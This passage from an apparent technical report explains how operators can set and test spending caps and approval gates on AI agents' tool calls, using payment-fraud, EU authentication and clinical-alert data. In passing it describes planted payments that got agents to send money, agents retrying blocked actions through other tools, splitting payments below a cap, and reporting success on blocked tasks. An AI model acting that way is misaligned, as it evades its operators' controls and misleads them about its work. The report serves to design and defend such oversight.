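The best cap depends on the cost of a false block. Moving from a $500 cap to a $200 cap stops four more bad payments, which saves $2,400, but adds 450 false blocks. The $200 cap is cheaper only if a false block costs less than about $5.33. Moving from $500 to $1,000 avoids 110 false blocks but lets through five more bad payments, which cost $3,000 in total, so the $1,000 cap is cheaper only if a false block costs more than about $27. An operator who is unsure whether a false block costs $8 or $20 can choose the $500 cap, because it is the cheapest of the three at both figures.

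The cost rule gives the same answer when applied to each range of amounts:

| Amount | Legitimate | Bad | Share that is bad | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 | 9,380 | 2 | 0.02% | Admit |
| $200 to $500 | 450 | 4 | 0.9% | Admit |
| $500 to $1,000 | 110 | 5 | 4.3% | Block |
| Over $1,000 | 40 | 9 | 18.4% | Block |

A cap's overall precision can be misleading. The $200 cap costs half as much as having no cap, and 2.9% of the 618 payments it refuses are bad, well above the 1.3% line. But the payments over $500 account for that result. Payments between $200 and $500 cost more to block than to admit.

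These shares are based on very few bad payments. Four observed cases are consistent with a long-run average of about one to ten a month. If the average were six, the $200 and $500 caps would cost the same, so one month of data isn't enough to tell which is better. The case against the $1,000 cap is stronger, because it would be cheaper than the $500 cap only if bad payments between $500 and $1,000 averaged fewer than 1.5 a month.

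A more specific rule can be better than any of these caps. Stripe advises merchants to account for customer history and product type, because rules that do so produce fewer false positives than blanket thresholds. Suppose 120 of the 150 legitimate payments over $500, and one of the 14 bad ones, go to payees the operator has paid before. If the $500 cap applies only to new payees, the gate blocks 30 legitimate payments and 13 bad ones, and the total cost falls from $4,800 to $4,440.

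### What a constant cost leaves out

The example assumes a $600 loss for every bad payment that gets through, but a $200 cap can't admit a payment of more than $200. Using a fixed figure therefore tends to overstate the losses under a tight cap and understate them under a loose one. Suppose instead that each loss equals the amount paid, and that bad payments average $100, $350, $750 and $2,000 in the four ranges. The three caps then cost $5,000, $2,800 and $5,670. The $500 cap is still the cheapest, and now remains so for any false-block cost between about $3 and $34.

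Losses can vary far more than this. In the banking tests by Yu and colleagues, planted payments to known payees got past the gate in 2.8% of attacked runs with the Gemma agent and cost $710, or about $89 per affected run. With the Llama agent, they got past it in 7.9% of runs and cost $41,250, or $3,750 per affected run. The rate was less than three times as high, but the average loss was 42 times as high. Almost all of the Llama agent's losses came from one task, in which the user had only asked a question and the agent sent four installments of $10,000. A cap on the total sent in a day would limit such a loss.

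False blocks also vary in cost. A late payroll payment does more damage than a late software subscription payment, and large legitimate payments may be the most urgent. An operator who can estimate the cost of each labelled error can add up those estimates instead of multiplying the number of errors by an average cost.

C_fa should include losses to users and third parties, because an operator that counts only its own losses may choose too loose a cap. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator and central bank, estimates that customers bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024. If the operator in the example bore only 15% of each $600 loss, it would count $90 per false allow. The $500 cap would then cost it $1,740 and the $1,000 cap $1,310, so it would choose the $1,000 cap, although that cap costs all parties together $2,120 more.

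Some harms, such as a leaked credential, have no agreed price. A team can then use the rule in reverse to find how much the harm would have to cost to justify blocking. If one call in 1,000 of a certain kind would leak a credential and a false block costs $8, blocking those calls is worthwhile once a leak costs more than about $8,000. People who can't agree on an exact cost may still agree on whether it is more than $8,000.

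### EU limits that depend on measured fraud

EU payment law sets the maximum size of a payment that can skip strong customer authentication according to the payment provider's fraud rate. This check requires payers to prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with a password and a phone. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, a provider may skip the check for a remote payment it judges low-risk if the provider's fraud rate is no higher than the rate in the table.

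| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can exempt card payments up to €250 but not €500. It must also score each payment in real time and find none of six warning signs, including malware, an abnormal location and a known fraud scenario.

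Under the regulation, the provider calculates its fraud rate for each type of remote payment by dividing the value of fraudulent payments by the value of all payments of that type over a rolling 90 days. The total includes payments that went through the full check. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. The EBA has confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption needs a low enough rate.

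The limits don't follow a simple cost rule. If the loss equals the amount, skipping the check is worthwhile as long as the chance of fraud times the amount is less than the cost of bothering the payer. For card payments at the top of each band, the table's rates give an expected loss of 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500, so the €500 limit is about three times as strict as the other two. The comparison is rough because a provider's average fraud rate isn't the risk of one payment at the limit.

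According to the EBA and ECB, the exemption covered about 29% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication in 2024. Providers are liable for unauthorized payments that they exempt, so a provider that sets its limit too high bears the resulting losses. Providers rarely use the exemption for remote credit transfers, possibly because they value security over convenience.

An operator could use the same design for agents, with a higher spending cap for an agent that has a lower measured rate of bad payments. A new agent would take a while to qualify because, by the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.13% of its payments are bad takes about 2,300 independent labelled payments with no bad ones. The operator should also add a limit on false blocks, which the EU rules lack. Those rules require providers to monitor fraud, average payment values and the use of exemptions, but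 not how many legitimate payments fail.

These rules will remain in use for some time. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote on new payment legislation, and reports that most of it would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Asking a person

Instead of allowing or refusing a call, a gate can send it to a person. If that person always decides correctly and each question costs C_ask, asking is the cheapest choice when:

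C_ask < p × C_fa and C_ask < (1 − p) × C_fb

If each question costs $2 and the other costs are those in the spending-cap example, this holds for any p between 0.33% and 75%, so the operator would ask about every payment over $200. The 618 questions would cost $1,236, and the two small bad payments that nobody sees would cost $1,200. The total, $2,436, is about half the cost of the $500 cap.

The table assumes that reviewers approve every legitimate payment but catch only 13.6% of the bad ones, the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected in Anthropic's study.

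| Ask about payments over | Questions | Share of bad payments caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 618 | 100% | $2,436 |
| $200 | 618 | 90% | $3,516 |
| $200 | 618 | 70% | $5,676 |
| $200 | 618 | 13.6% | $11,767 |
| $500 | 164 | 90% | $4,768 |

Sending every payment over $200 to a reviewer is cheaper than blocking every payment over $500 only if the reviewer catches at least about 78% of the bad payments. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the reviews save almost nothing compared with having no cap.

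Every added question can also lower the share of bad payments that the reviewer catches. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad payments with 164 questions a month but only 70% with 618, the longer list costs $908 more in total. The $2 per question covers only the time it takes, not the cost of bad payments that the reviewer misses elsewhere because of it.

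Stripe describes a similar problem with manual review of card payments. A long, slow queue either delays legitimate customers or leaves fraud unreviewed, so Stripe recommends reviewing the riskiest payments first. An agent's operator also has to decide what happens to a held call if no reviewer responds. Letting the call expire after an hour causes false blocks when reviewers are slow to approve legitimate calls, while running it anyway can cause false allows.

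#### Drug-interaction alerts

Hospitals have long used software that interrupts people to ask for a decision. When a doctor orders two medicines that may interact, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. Across the studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of these alerts.

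An override doesn't prove that the alert was a false alarm. Across the same studies, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts (92.2%). The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). If the doctors did what they wrote, many of these alerts were useful even though the orders went ahead.

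*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* also notes that a doctor who overrides an alert may still respond to it by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart test. In its survey, 88.4% of respondents rated the alerts moderately to very useful, despite the high override rate. Counting every approved agent call as a false alarm would likewise be a mistake, because the warning may have led the user to make a backup before approving a deletion.

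The usual remedy for too many alerts is tiering, in which the software interrupts doctors only for serious interactions and shows minor ones quietly or not at all. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary-care practices that had screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, compared with about 8% at the Saudi hospital. Tiering may explain some of the difference, but the practices and the hospital also differ in their patients, doctors and software, so the comparison can't show how much the screening contributed.

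Screening did not prevent bad overrides. Reviewers judged only 338 of 496 sampled overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, so the share may differ among other providers. Severe ratings don't ensure compliance either. *Overall performance* cites a study in which doctors overrode 87.3% of the most severe alerts.

A single noisy rule can also cause much of the burden. In *Overall performance*, more than half of the alerts were for combining the anti-nausea drug ondansetron with other drugs that affect heart rhythm, and doctors overrode 96.5% of these alerts. An operator whose gate shows a similar pattern should first repair or narrow that rule, since loosening every threshold would also weaken the rules that work.

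#### Money-laundering alerts

Banks that monitor accounts for money laundering also send alerts to people. A rule flags a transaction, an analyst investigates, and the bank files a report with the authorities if the activity still looks suspicious. The share of alerts that lead to a report, called the yield, resembles block precision. However, a report is a less reliable label because it records only a suspicion, and the bank often never learns whether the customer was guilty.

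A low yield doesn't necessarily mean the limit is wrong. If 5% of alerts lead to a report and each investigation costs $30, the bank pays $600 per report, which may be reasonable for serious crime. The yield also doesn't cover transactions below the limit. To see what a lower limit would add, analysts can investigate a random sample of transactions just under the current one. Similarly, an operator that caps an agent's payments at $500 can review a sample of those between $400 and $500.

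### Tuning on one sample and testing on another

A limit usually looks better on the log used to choose it than on new calls, because the operator chose it partly for its luck on that log. Suppose ten limits all have a true cost of $5,000 a month, and chance moves each measured cost by a standard deviation of $1,000. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measurements will average about $3,500. Limits tested on one log share many of the same payments, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

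The remedy is to test the cap on held-out data. The operator uses payments from January to March to choose the cap, freezes it, and reports the error rates and cost from April. If the April results lead to another change, the new cap needs a test on May, because April is now part of the tuning data. Splitting by date also shows whether the cap still works when traffic changes, which a random split of one period would hide. If the operator splits by session instead, all calls from a session should go on the same side, because they resemble each other.

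Yu and colleagues revised their banking policy for AgentDojo using the same tasks on which they then measured benign utility. The first version required the user to confirm a change in a separate message. AgentDojo's users give one instruction and never reply, so this clause made legitimate tasks fail. After seeing these failures in runs without an attack, the researchers instead required that the user's own messages ask for the change. They also edited the clause on payees. They acknowledge that the resulting benign utility of 70.8% isn't a held-out figure.

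The revision was sensible for the benchmark, but it may not suit live use, where a customer can answer a request for confirmation. It also probably moved the gate along the curve instead of improving it, because the original clause would have refused unconfirmed changes, including the planted payments to known payees that the revised rules let through. Yu and colleagues did not look at attacked runs when they made the revision, so the attack results are less exposed to this kind of tuning than the utility result.

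Yu and colleagues also designed some of the conditions and checks with the Slack, travel and workspace suites in mind. They later ran the same rules with Llama in place of Gemma, which tests whether the rules depend on one model's behavior. The tasks were the same, so this doesn't test how the rules would work on new requests.

They chose their 90% threshold for flagging faulty rules in a similar way. They set it below 100% so that it would catch the faulty telecom rule, and it has not yet caught a fault that wasn't used to choose it.

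Once a new threshold has been tested offline, Stripe recommends trying it on a sample of live transactions before applying it to all of them. The trial shows whether the threshold improves the trade-off between fraud and approvals or only shifts it. If the operator lowers the cap from $500 to $200, the trade-off only shifts, because false blocks rise as false allows fall. The change is still worthwhile if it reduces the total cost of both errors on calls that were not used to choose the cap.

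### When to re-tune

The best limit can change even if the rules and the costs stay the same. In the spending-cap example, it can change when the number of bad payments changes, even if their spread across the four ranges does not.

| Bad payments a month | Cost with $200 cap | Cost with $500 cap | Cost with $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,400 | $3,000 | $3,620 |
| 20 | $6,000 | $4,800 | $6,920 |
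| 40 | $7,200 | $8,400 | $13,520 |

The $200 cap is the cheapest when there are more than 30 bad payments a month. But an operator shouldn't change the cap every time the monthly count changes, because if the long-run average is 20, most months will have between 12 and 29 bad payments by chance alone.

The EU rules allow for chance fluctuations in a provider's fraud rate. A provider whose rate exceeds the limit must report it to the authorities immediately, but it loses the exemption for that range of amounts only after two consecutive quarters above the limit. It may use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit. If chance pushes a sound provider over the limit in one quarter out of ten, and quarters are independent, the probability that two given consecutive quarters are both over is 1%. Waiting for a second quarter also delays the response to a real increase. For an agent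 that can send large sums, it is safer to tighten the cap after the first clear sign of harm and loosen it only after a longer period of good results.

Some changes call for a new test whatever the recent error rates are:

- The operator switches to a new model, adds a tool or rewrites the policy.
- The agent starts serving different customers or handling larger payments.
- The cost of an error changes, for example because staff can no longer finish a failed task the same day.
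- Reviewers start approving almost everything, or the queue grows faster than they can clear it.

Attackers may also adapt to a limit. The EBA and ECB found that most kinds of exempted remote card payments had fraud rates above the overall card fraud rate, and they suggest that fraudsters may aim for payments that qualify for common exemptions. For a gate, a growing cluster of payments just below the cap would be a warning sign. The payments could come from an attacker who has found the limit, or from an agent that read "limit $500" in a refusal and split an $800 invoice in two. If the invoice was legitimate, the operator may need a higher cap for that payee. If it was not, a limit on the total sent to each payee would work better than a lower cap, which would only lead to smaller installments.

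## Which payment-screening methods and rates hold for agents

Most of the methods that payment firms use to estimate false declines also work for agents' tool calls, but the firms' rates don't carry over. Weighting each admitted case by 1 divided by its probability of admission is arithmetic, so it works for refunds and file edits as well as card payments. Stripe's false-decline rate of 0.1% describes one company's system on its merchants' payments. Applying that rate to an agent assumes that the agent's calls resemble those payments, which nobody has shown.

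### When a false-positive rate carries over

A gate's overall false-positive rate is an average of its rates on different kinds of call, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of (share of legitimate calls × false-positive rate for that kind)

Except by coincidence, the rate applies to another agent only if the mix of legitimate actions and the rule's behavior on each kind of action both stay the same. The table shows a hypothetical gate that checks two agents. One does research and mostly reads, while the other does sales and often writes to people outside the company.

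| Kind of call | False-positive rate | Research agent's mix | False blocks per 10,000 calls | Sales agent's mix | False blocks per 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 0.1% | 80% | 8 | 40% | 4 |
| Local writes | 1% | 15% | 15 | 30% | 30 |
| Outside messages | 10% | 5% | 50 | 30% | 300 |
| All | | 100% | 73 (0.73%) | 100% | 334 (3.34%) |

Both agents use the same gate, but the sales agent's false-block rate is 4.6 times the research agent's. If errors are independent, 31% of the research agent's 50-call tasks contain at least one false block, compared with 82% of the sales agent's.

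The sales agent's operator cannot estimate that agent's rate from the 0.73% alone. If the tester also publishes the three separate rates, the operator can weight them by the agent's own mix of calls and get 3.34% without labelling any refusals. Epidemiologists call this direct standardization and use it to compare death rates between towns whose residents differ in age. The weights should reflect the mix of legitimate calls, but if harmful calls are rare, the mix of all calls in the log is close enough.

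The calculation fails if the rule treats calls of the same kind differently. Suppose the gate blocks every message to a new address, and the rate on outside messages is 10% because one legitimate message in ten goes to a new address. If half of the sales agent's messages go to new contacts, its rate on messages is 50% and its overall rate is 15.3%. Splitting outside messages into known and new recipients would fix the estimate. Such differences probably explain part of the gap between the auto mode and AmPermBench figures, and part of the spread across AgentDojo's suites.

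Block precision also depends on how common harmful calls are. If the hypothetical gate misses 10% of harmful calls and 0.1% of all calls are harmful, 11% of the calls it blocks from the research agent are harmful, compared with 2.6% for the sales agent. If 1% of all calls are harmful, the figures rise to 55% and 21%.

A precision figure from one payment business doesn't hold even for another, because precision depends on how common fraud is. Stripe's engineers put fraud at about one payment in 1,000, while Visa Acceptance Solutions puts merchants' average fraud rate at 3.5% of orders. The two companies may count fraud differently, which is another reason not to apply either rate elsewhere.

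### The agent changes the rate

The rate can differ between agents even when the tasks and the rules are the same. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied whether models that refuse a harmful request in words still attempt it through tool calls. They wrote fixed tests that flag forbidden calls, such as reading patient records or production passwords. They also ran 12 legitimate scenarios, two in each of six fields, to see how often the tests flagged them. Each scenario ran with six models under several prompts and settings, with three repetitions.

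The tests scored behavior but did not block it. In a third of the runs, an enforcement layer blocked the forbidden calls only after the tests had scored them.

| Model | Legitimate interactions | Interactions with a flagged call | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 648 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 together | 1,944 | 26 | 1.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 647 | 29 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 648 | 92 | 14.2% |
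| All six | 3,887 | 147 | 3.8% |

The prompt's wording also affected how often the tests fired. They fired in 1.8% of interactions under a neutral prompt, 1.9% under a prompt that stressed safety, and 7.7% under a prompt that told the model to call tools proactively. An operator who adds such an instruction to an agent's prompt needs to remeasure how often the gate fires, even if the model and the rules haven't changed.

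The effect of such a prompt is hard to predict. On the harmful requests in the same benchmark, encouragement to use tools led five of the six models to make more calls, as one would expect, but cut DeepSeek's average from 3.4 calls per interaction to 1.8. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain the drop.

These are rates per interaction, so a model that makes more calls has more chances to trigger a test. They also count a request as legitimate even if the agent makes a call the request didn't need. In one scenario, the user asked only for the value of a logging setting. DeepSeek looked it up, then made a second call that would return the entire configuration, including any secrets. Blocking that second call would have been correct under the task-need standard. Some of the 147 are probably correct flags of this kind, but the rates still show that the agent affects how often fixed rules fire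 on legitimate requests.

The exact figures mean little for other work because they come from only 12 scenarios. The upper limit on Claude's rate is about 0.5% if its 648 runs were independent, but 22% if only the 12 scenarios count as independent.

The same experiment gives some support to shadow mode. On harmful requests under the neutral prompt, silent logging changed the share of interactions with a forbidden attempt by at most 2.7 percentage points for any model, as expected, since the logging is invisible to the model. Actual blocking changed the share by at most 4.5 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the test could easily have missed an effect smaller than 10 points. A silent log should therefore indicate fairly well how often an agent first attempts a forbidden call.

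### Labels without chargebacks

After a payment, the cardholder may dispute it or the card network may send an early fraud warning, and Stripe now tries to predict both. Tool calls produce neither signal. Some mistaken calls do leave a trace, for example when someone restores a deleted file, reverts a code change or reverses a refund. But only calls that the gate allowed can leave such traces, and many mistakes leave none.

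The pass-through sample still works for agents if it includes only reversible actions and reviewers label them, so the operator doesn't have to wait for disputes. A reviewer can label a call the same day. At the same assumed rate of change, this faster labeling cuts Deng's allowance for change since the audits from 3 percentage points with month-old audits to 0.1 with day-old labels. But the operator has to correct for the reviewers' mistakes.

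The program also has to know which actions it can reverse. Current tool definitions contain a name, a description and parameters. Cartagena and Teixeira propose adding fields for whether an action is reversible, how much personal data it exposes and what authorization it requires. An operator would still have to check these fields, because a wrong entry could put an irreversible deletion into the sample.

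### Retries and new plans

Cartagena and Teixeira observed in preliminary work that some models stopped after a denial, while others retried aggressively through other tools. In extreme cases, a model reported success on a task that enforcement had blocked.

If a pass-through sample uses one random decision per session, as Manapat advises for card payments, that decision must apply to every attempt at the same result, including attempts through other tools. Otherwise an agent that tries 20 routes gets 20 chances to be let through.

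An evaluator should group the attempts at each refund, because retries can inflate the false-block rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 legitimate refunds and the gate blocks 20 of them. The agent retries 15 of the 20 three times each, and the gate blocks every retry. The log shows 65 false blocks in 1,045 calls, or 6.2%, although the gate blocked only 2% of the refunds. The evaluator should also record whether each refund eventually went through, using the records rather than the agent's own report, which may be wrong.

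Velocity checks still work for agents, but they need different limits. FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* points out that an authorized agent can legitimately make hundreds of purchases in seconds, and concludes that speed no longer works as a warning sign. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, adds that banks have no baseline yet for normal agent behavior. An operator with a gate is better placed than a bank because it has logs of its own agent. The operator can use them to set a limit that normal sessions almost never reach but that will still stop an agent stuck in a loop.

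### One faulty rule, many identical agents

Cardholders differ in their devices, habits and banks, so a faulty payment rule usually affects only some of them. But a company may run hundreds of copies of one agent with the same model and instructions, so a faulty rule can stop them all within minutes.

Suppose 500 copies of an agent each make 100 legitimate calls a day. A supplier changes its email domain, and a rule that allows only the old domain blocks every message to that supplier. If each copy tries to send four such messages before someone fixes the rule the next morning, the gate wrongly blocks 2,000 messages. That adds only 0.13 percentage points to the monthly false-positive rate, but it adds 4 points to that day's rate, and no copy can reach the supplier until the rule is fixed.

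Payment firms try new rules on a share of live traffic, and an operator can do the same by enabling a rule for a few copies of the agent. But a trial in May wouldn't have caught a domain change in June, so the operator also needs a count of refusals by rule and by hour, and a fallback for when one rule's count jumps, such as sending the affected calls to a person. A jump is easier to notice when the agents are uniform, because 2,000 refusals from one rule in a day are hard to miss.

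If faults arrive in bursts, the tester should also compute the confidence interval by resampling whole days instead of whole sessions. Resampling sessions counts 500 sessions with the same fault as 500 separate pieces of evidence.

### Harms without a price

A payment firm can report fraud by value as well as by count, because the loss is roughly the amount paid plus fees. But the losses from many of an agent's worst mistakes, such as leaking a password, have no agreed monetary value.

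Weighting errors by the harm they cause still makes sense, but a single weighted rate depends heavily on the weights. For example, 100 false allows might consist of 99 unneeded reads and one irreversible transfer. Under Sharma and colleagues' weights of 1 for a read and 27 for the transfer, the transfer accounts for 21% of the total harm. If the transfer is 10,000 times as harmful as a read, it accounts for 99%. The operator should therefore report errors separately for each class of harm and set a limit for each.

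A log from a period without a disaster also understates the average loss. For the worst class, the observed number of misses will usually be zero, so the operator should use the upper confidence limit on how often a miss happens.

### Attackers who adapt

Fraudsters are already interested in agents. *Know your merchant in agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) cites Visa figures showing that dark-web posts about AI agent tools rose by more than 450% in the six months to late 2025, and that malicious transactions started by bots rose by 25% worldwide. The first figure counts posts rather than attacks, and the second includes ordinary bots as well as AI agents.

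Testing on later data and re-tuning regularly work for both payment screening and agent gates. An agent's operator also has to test with fresh attacks on the material that the agent reads. Vorniceanu describes a case in which ChatGPT answered a request for popular handbags with sources that included fake shops posing as a British retailer. A shopper who buys from such a shop uses a genuine card and wants a bag, so a check for stolen cards would not flag the purchase, and a gate would need to check the seller.

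Attackers mostly affect the base rate and the false-negative rate. They can also cause false blocks, for example by planting text that makes an agent use up its hourly allowance on useless calls, so that the gate refuses the legitimate calls that follow. The operator may cause more false blocks by tightening the rules in response to an attack. Every re-test should therefore measure the false-positive rate, even if the only reason for the test is a new kind of attack.

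### Purchases made by agents

When an AI agent shops for someone, merchants' and banks' fraud rules screen the purchase it proposes. No card network, processor or researcher appears to have published a measured rate at which these rules decline agents' purchases. Measuring how often they decline legitimate purchases would be even harder. The published figures cover sales, successful fraud and vendors' opinions.

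Agent purchases are growing fast from a tiny base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders around Black Friday as in the previous year's peak season. Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but made well under 1% of purchases, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*.

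The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. A rule that holds every order above $200 would therefore probably hold a larger share of agent orders than of direct purchases. This is another example of the action-mix problem.

The rules may also treat an agent's order differently from an otherwise identical order placed by a person. Stripe's Sadanani explains in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that mouse movements, browser fingerprints and battery levels disappear when no person is at the checkout. When Riskified, a fraud-screening company, tested ChatGPT's checkout, 34% of the data that fraud models typically use was missing, according to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*.

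Vendors disagree about which error this causes. Riskified's team found that the checkout approved orders it should have declined. The Paypers also reports a separate test of the agent checkout that Stripe developed with OpenAI. A deliberately suspicious order went through there, while the same merchant's ordinary website declined a second one. The test used only one order per channel, and the first may have made the merchant's system more likely to decline the second. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute-management services, warns in Financial IT that fraud systems block legitimate agents because the agents look almost identical to malicious bots, but it gives no rate.

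Both could be right, because the effect of missing device data depends on how the rule is written, as it does with a gate. If the data is missing, a rule that requires a familiar device blocks the order, while a rule that forbids suspicious devices lets it through.

Sadanani reports fraud rates "near zero" since Stripe launched its agent checkout with large retailers. That figure doesn't show how many legitimate orders Stripe declined. The low rate could come from good screening, from strict screening, or from fraudsters who haven't yet targeted agent checkout. In *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* (Krauss, 2026), a product head at Ashley, one of those retailers, says rule-based detection "was not going to be sufficient" for agent purchases. The article, also from Stripe, gives no error rate for Ashley's rules.

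#### Blanket bans and spending caps

Some companies refuse agents outright. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases by agents to which users have given their cards. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Amazon shut out Meta's shopping agent, Muse, but may reverse the decision, and that United Airlines bars outside agents from booking flights. Walmart plans to admit Muse with limits.

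All of these refusals are correct under the written-policy standard. If the standard is user authorization, a ban has a 100% false-positive rate for the purchases it covers, because it refuses every one that a customer legitimately requested. Any future decline rate for agents will therefore depend on whether it counts refusals caused by bans. Enforcing a limit that the customer set is correct by either standard. Walmart shoppers, for example, can cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), so a $200 cap would correctly block a $218 order.

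#### Measuring the missing rate

Chargebacks will be weaker fraud labels for agents' purchases than for people's, because a customer may dispute a charge when the agent bought the wrong size rather than because of fraud. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks warned in September 2026 of unclear liability and of dispute processes that leave out some of the parties involved. Liability rules also vary between companies. American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*, while Target's terms treat whatever an agent buys as authorized by the shopper.

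Complaints will miss even more false declines when agents do the buying than they do now. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* says the customer may never take part in the checkout, so it may fail without anyone noticing. The agent may then buy the item elsewhere. The merchant can't easily see that either, because retailers struggle to connect agents' visits to sales, as PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports.

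New payment protocols could supply a better label. Mastercard ties a payment credential to one agent and a consent policy, and Google's protocol includes a signed limit on what the agent may spend. A merchant could check a declined order against that limit without waiting for a dispute. This would show whether the user had authorized the amount, but not whether the agent had chosen the right product or an honest shop. Orders placed through these protocols may also be unusual, since only 20% of agent orders on Forter's network went through a commerce protocol in the week of Black Friday.

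A single merchant will rarely have enough cases for a useful pass-through sample. If a merchant had 100,000 orders a month and 0.5% came from agents, a rule that declined 2% of those 500 agent orders would refuse ten. A 5% pass-through sample would admit one of these every two months. The merchant would do better to ask all ten customers whether they had told an agent to buy the item. A processor could pool agent orders from thousands of merchants to get a large enough pass-through sample, but it would have to report the results by type of merchant and by agent, since both affect the rate.
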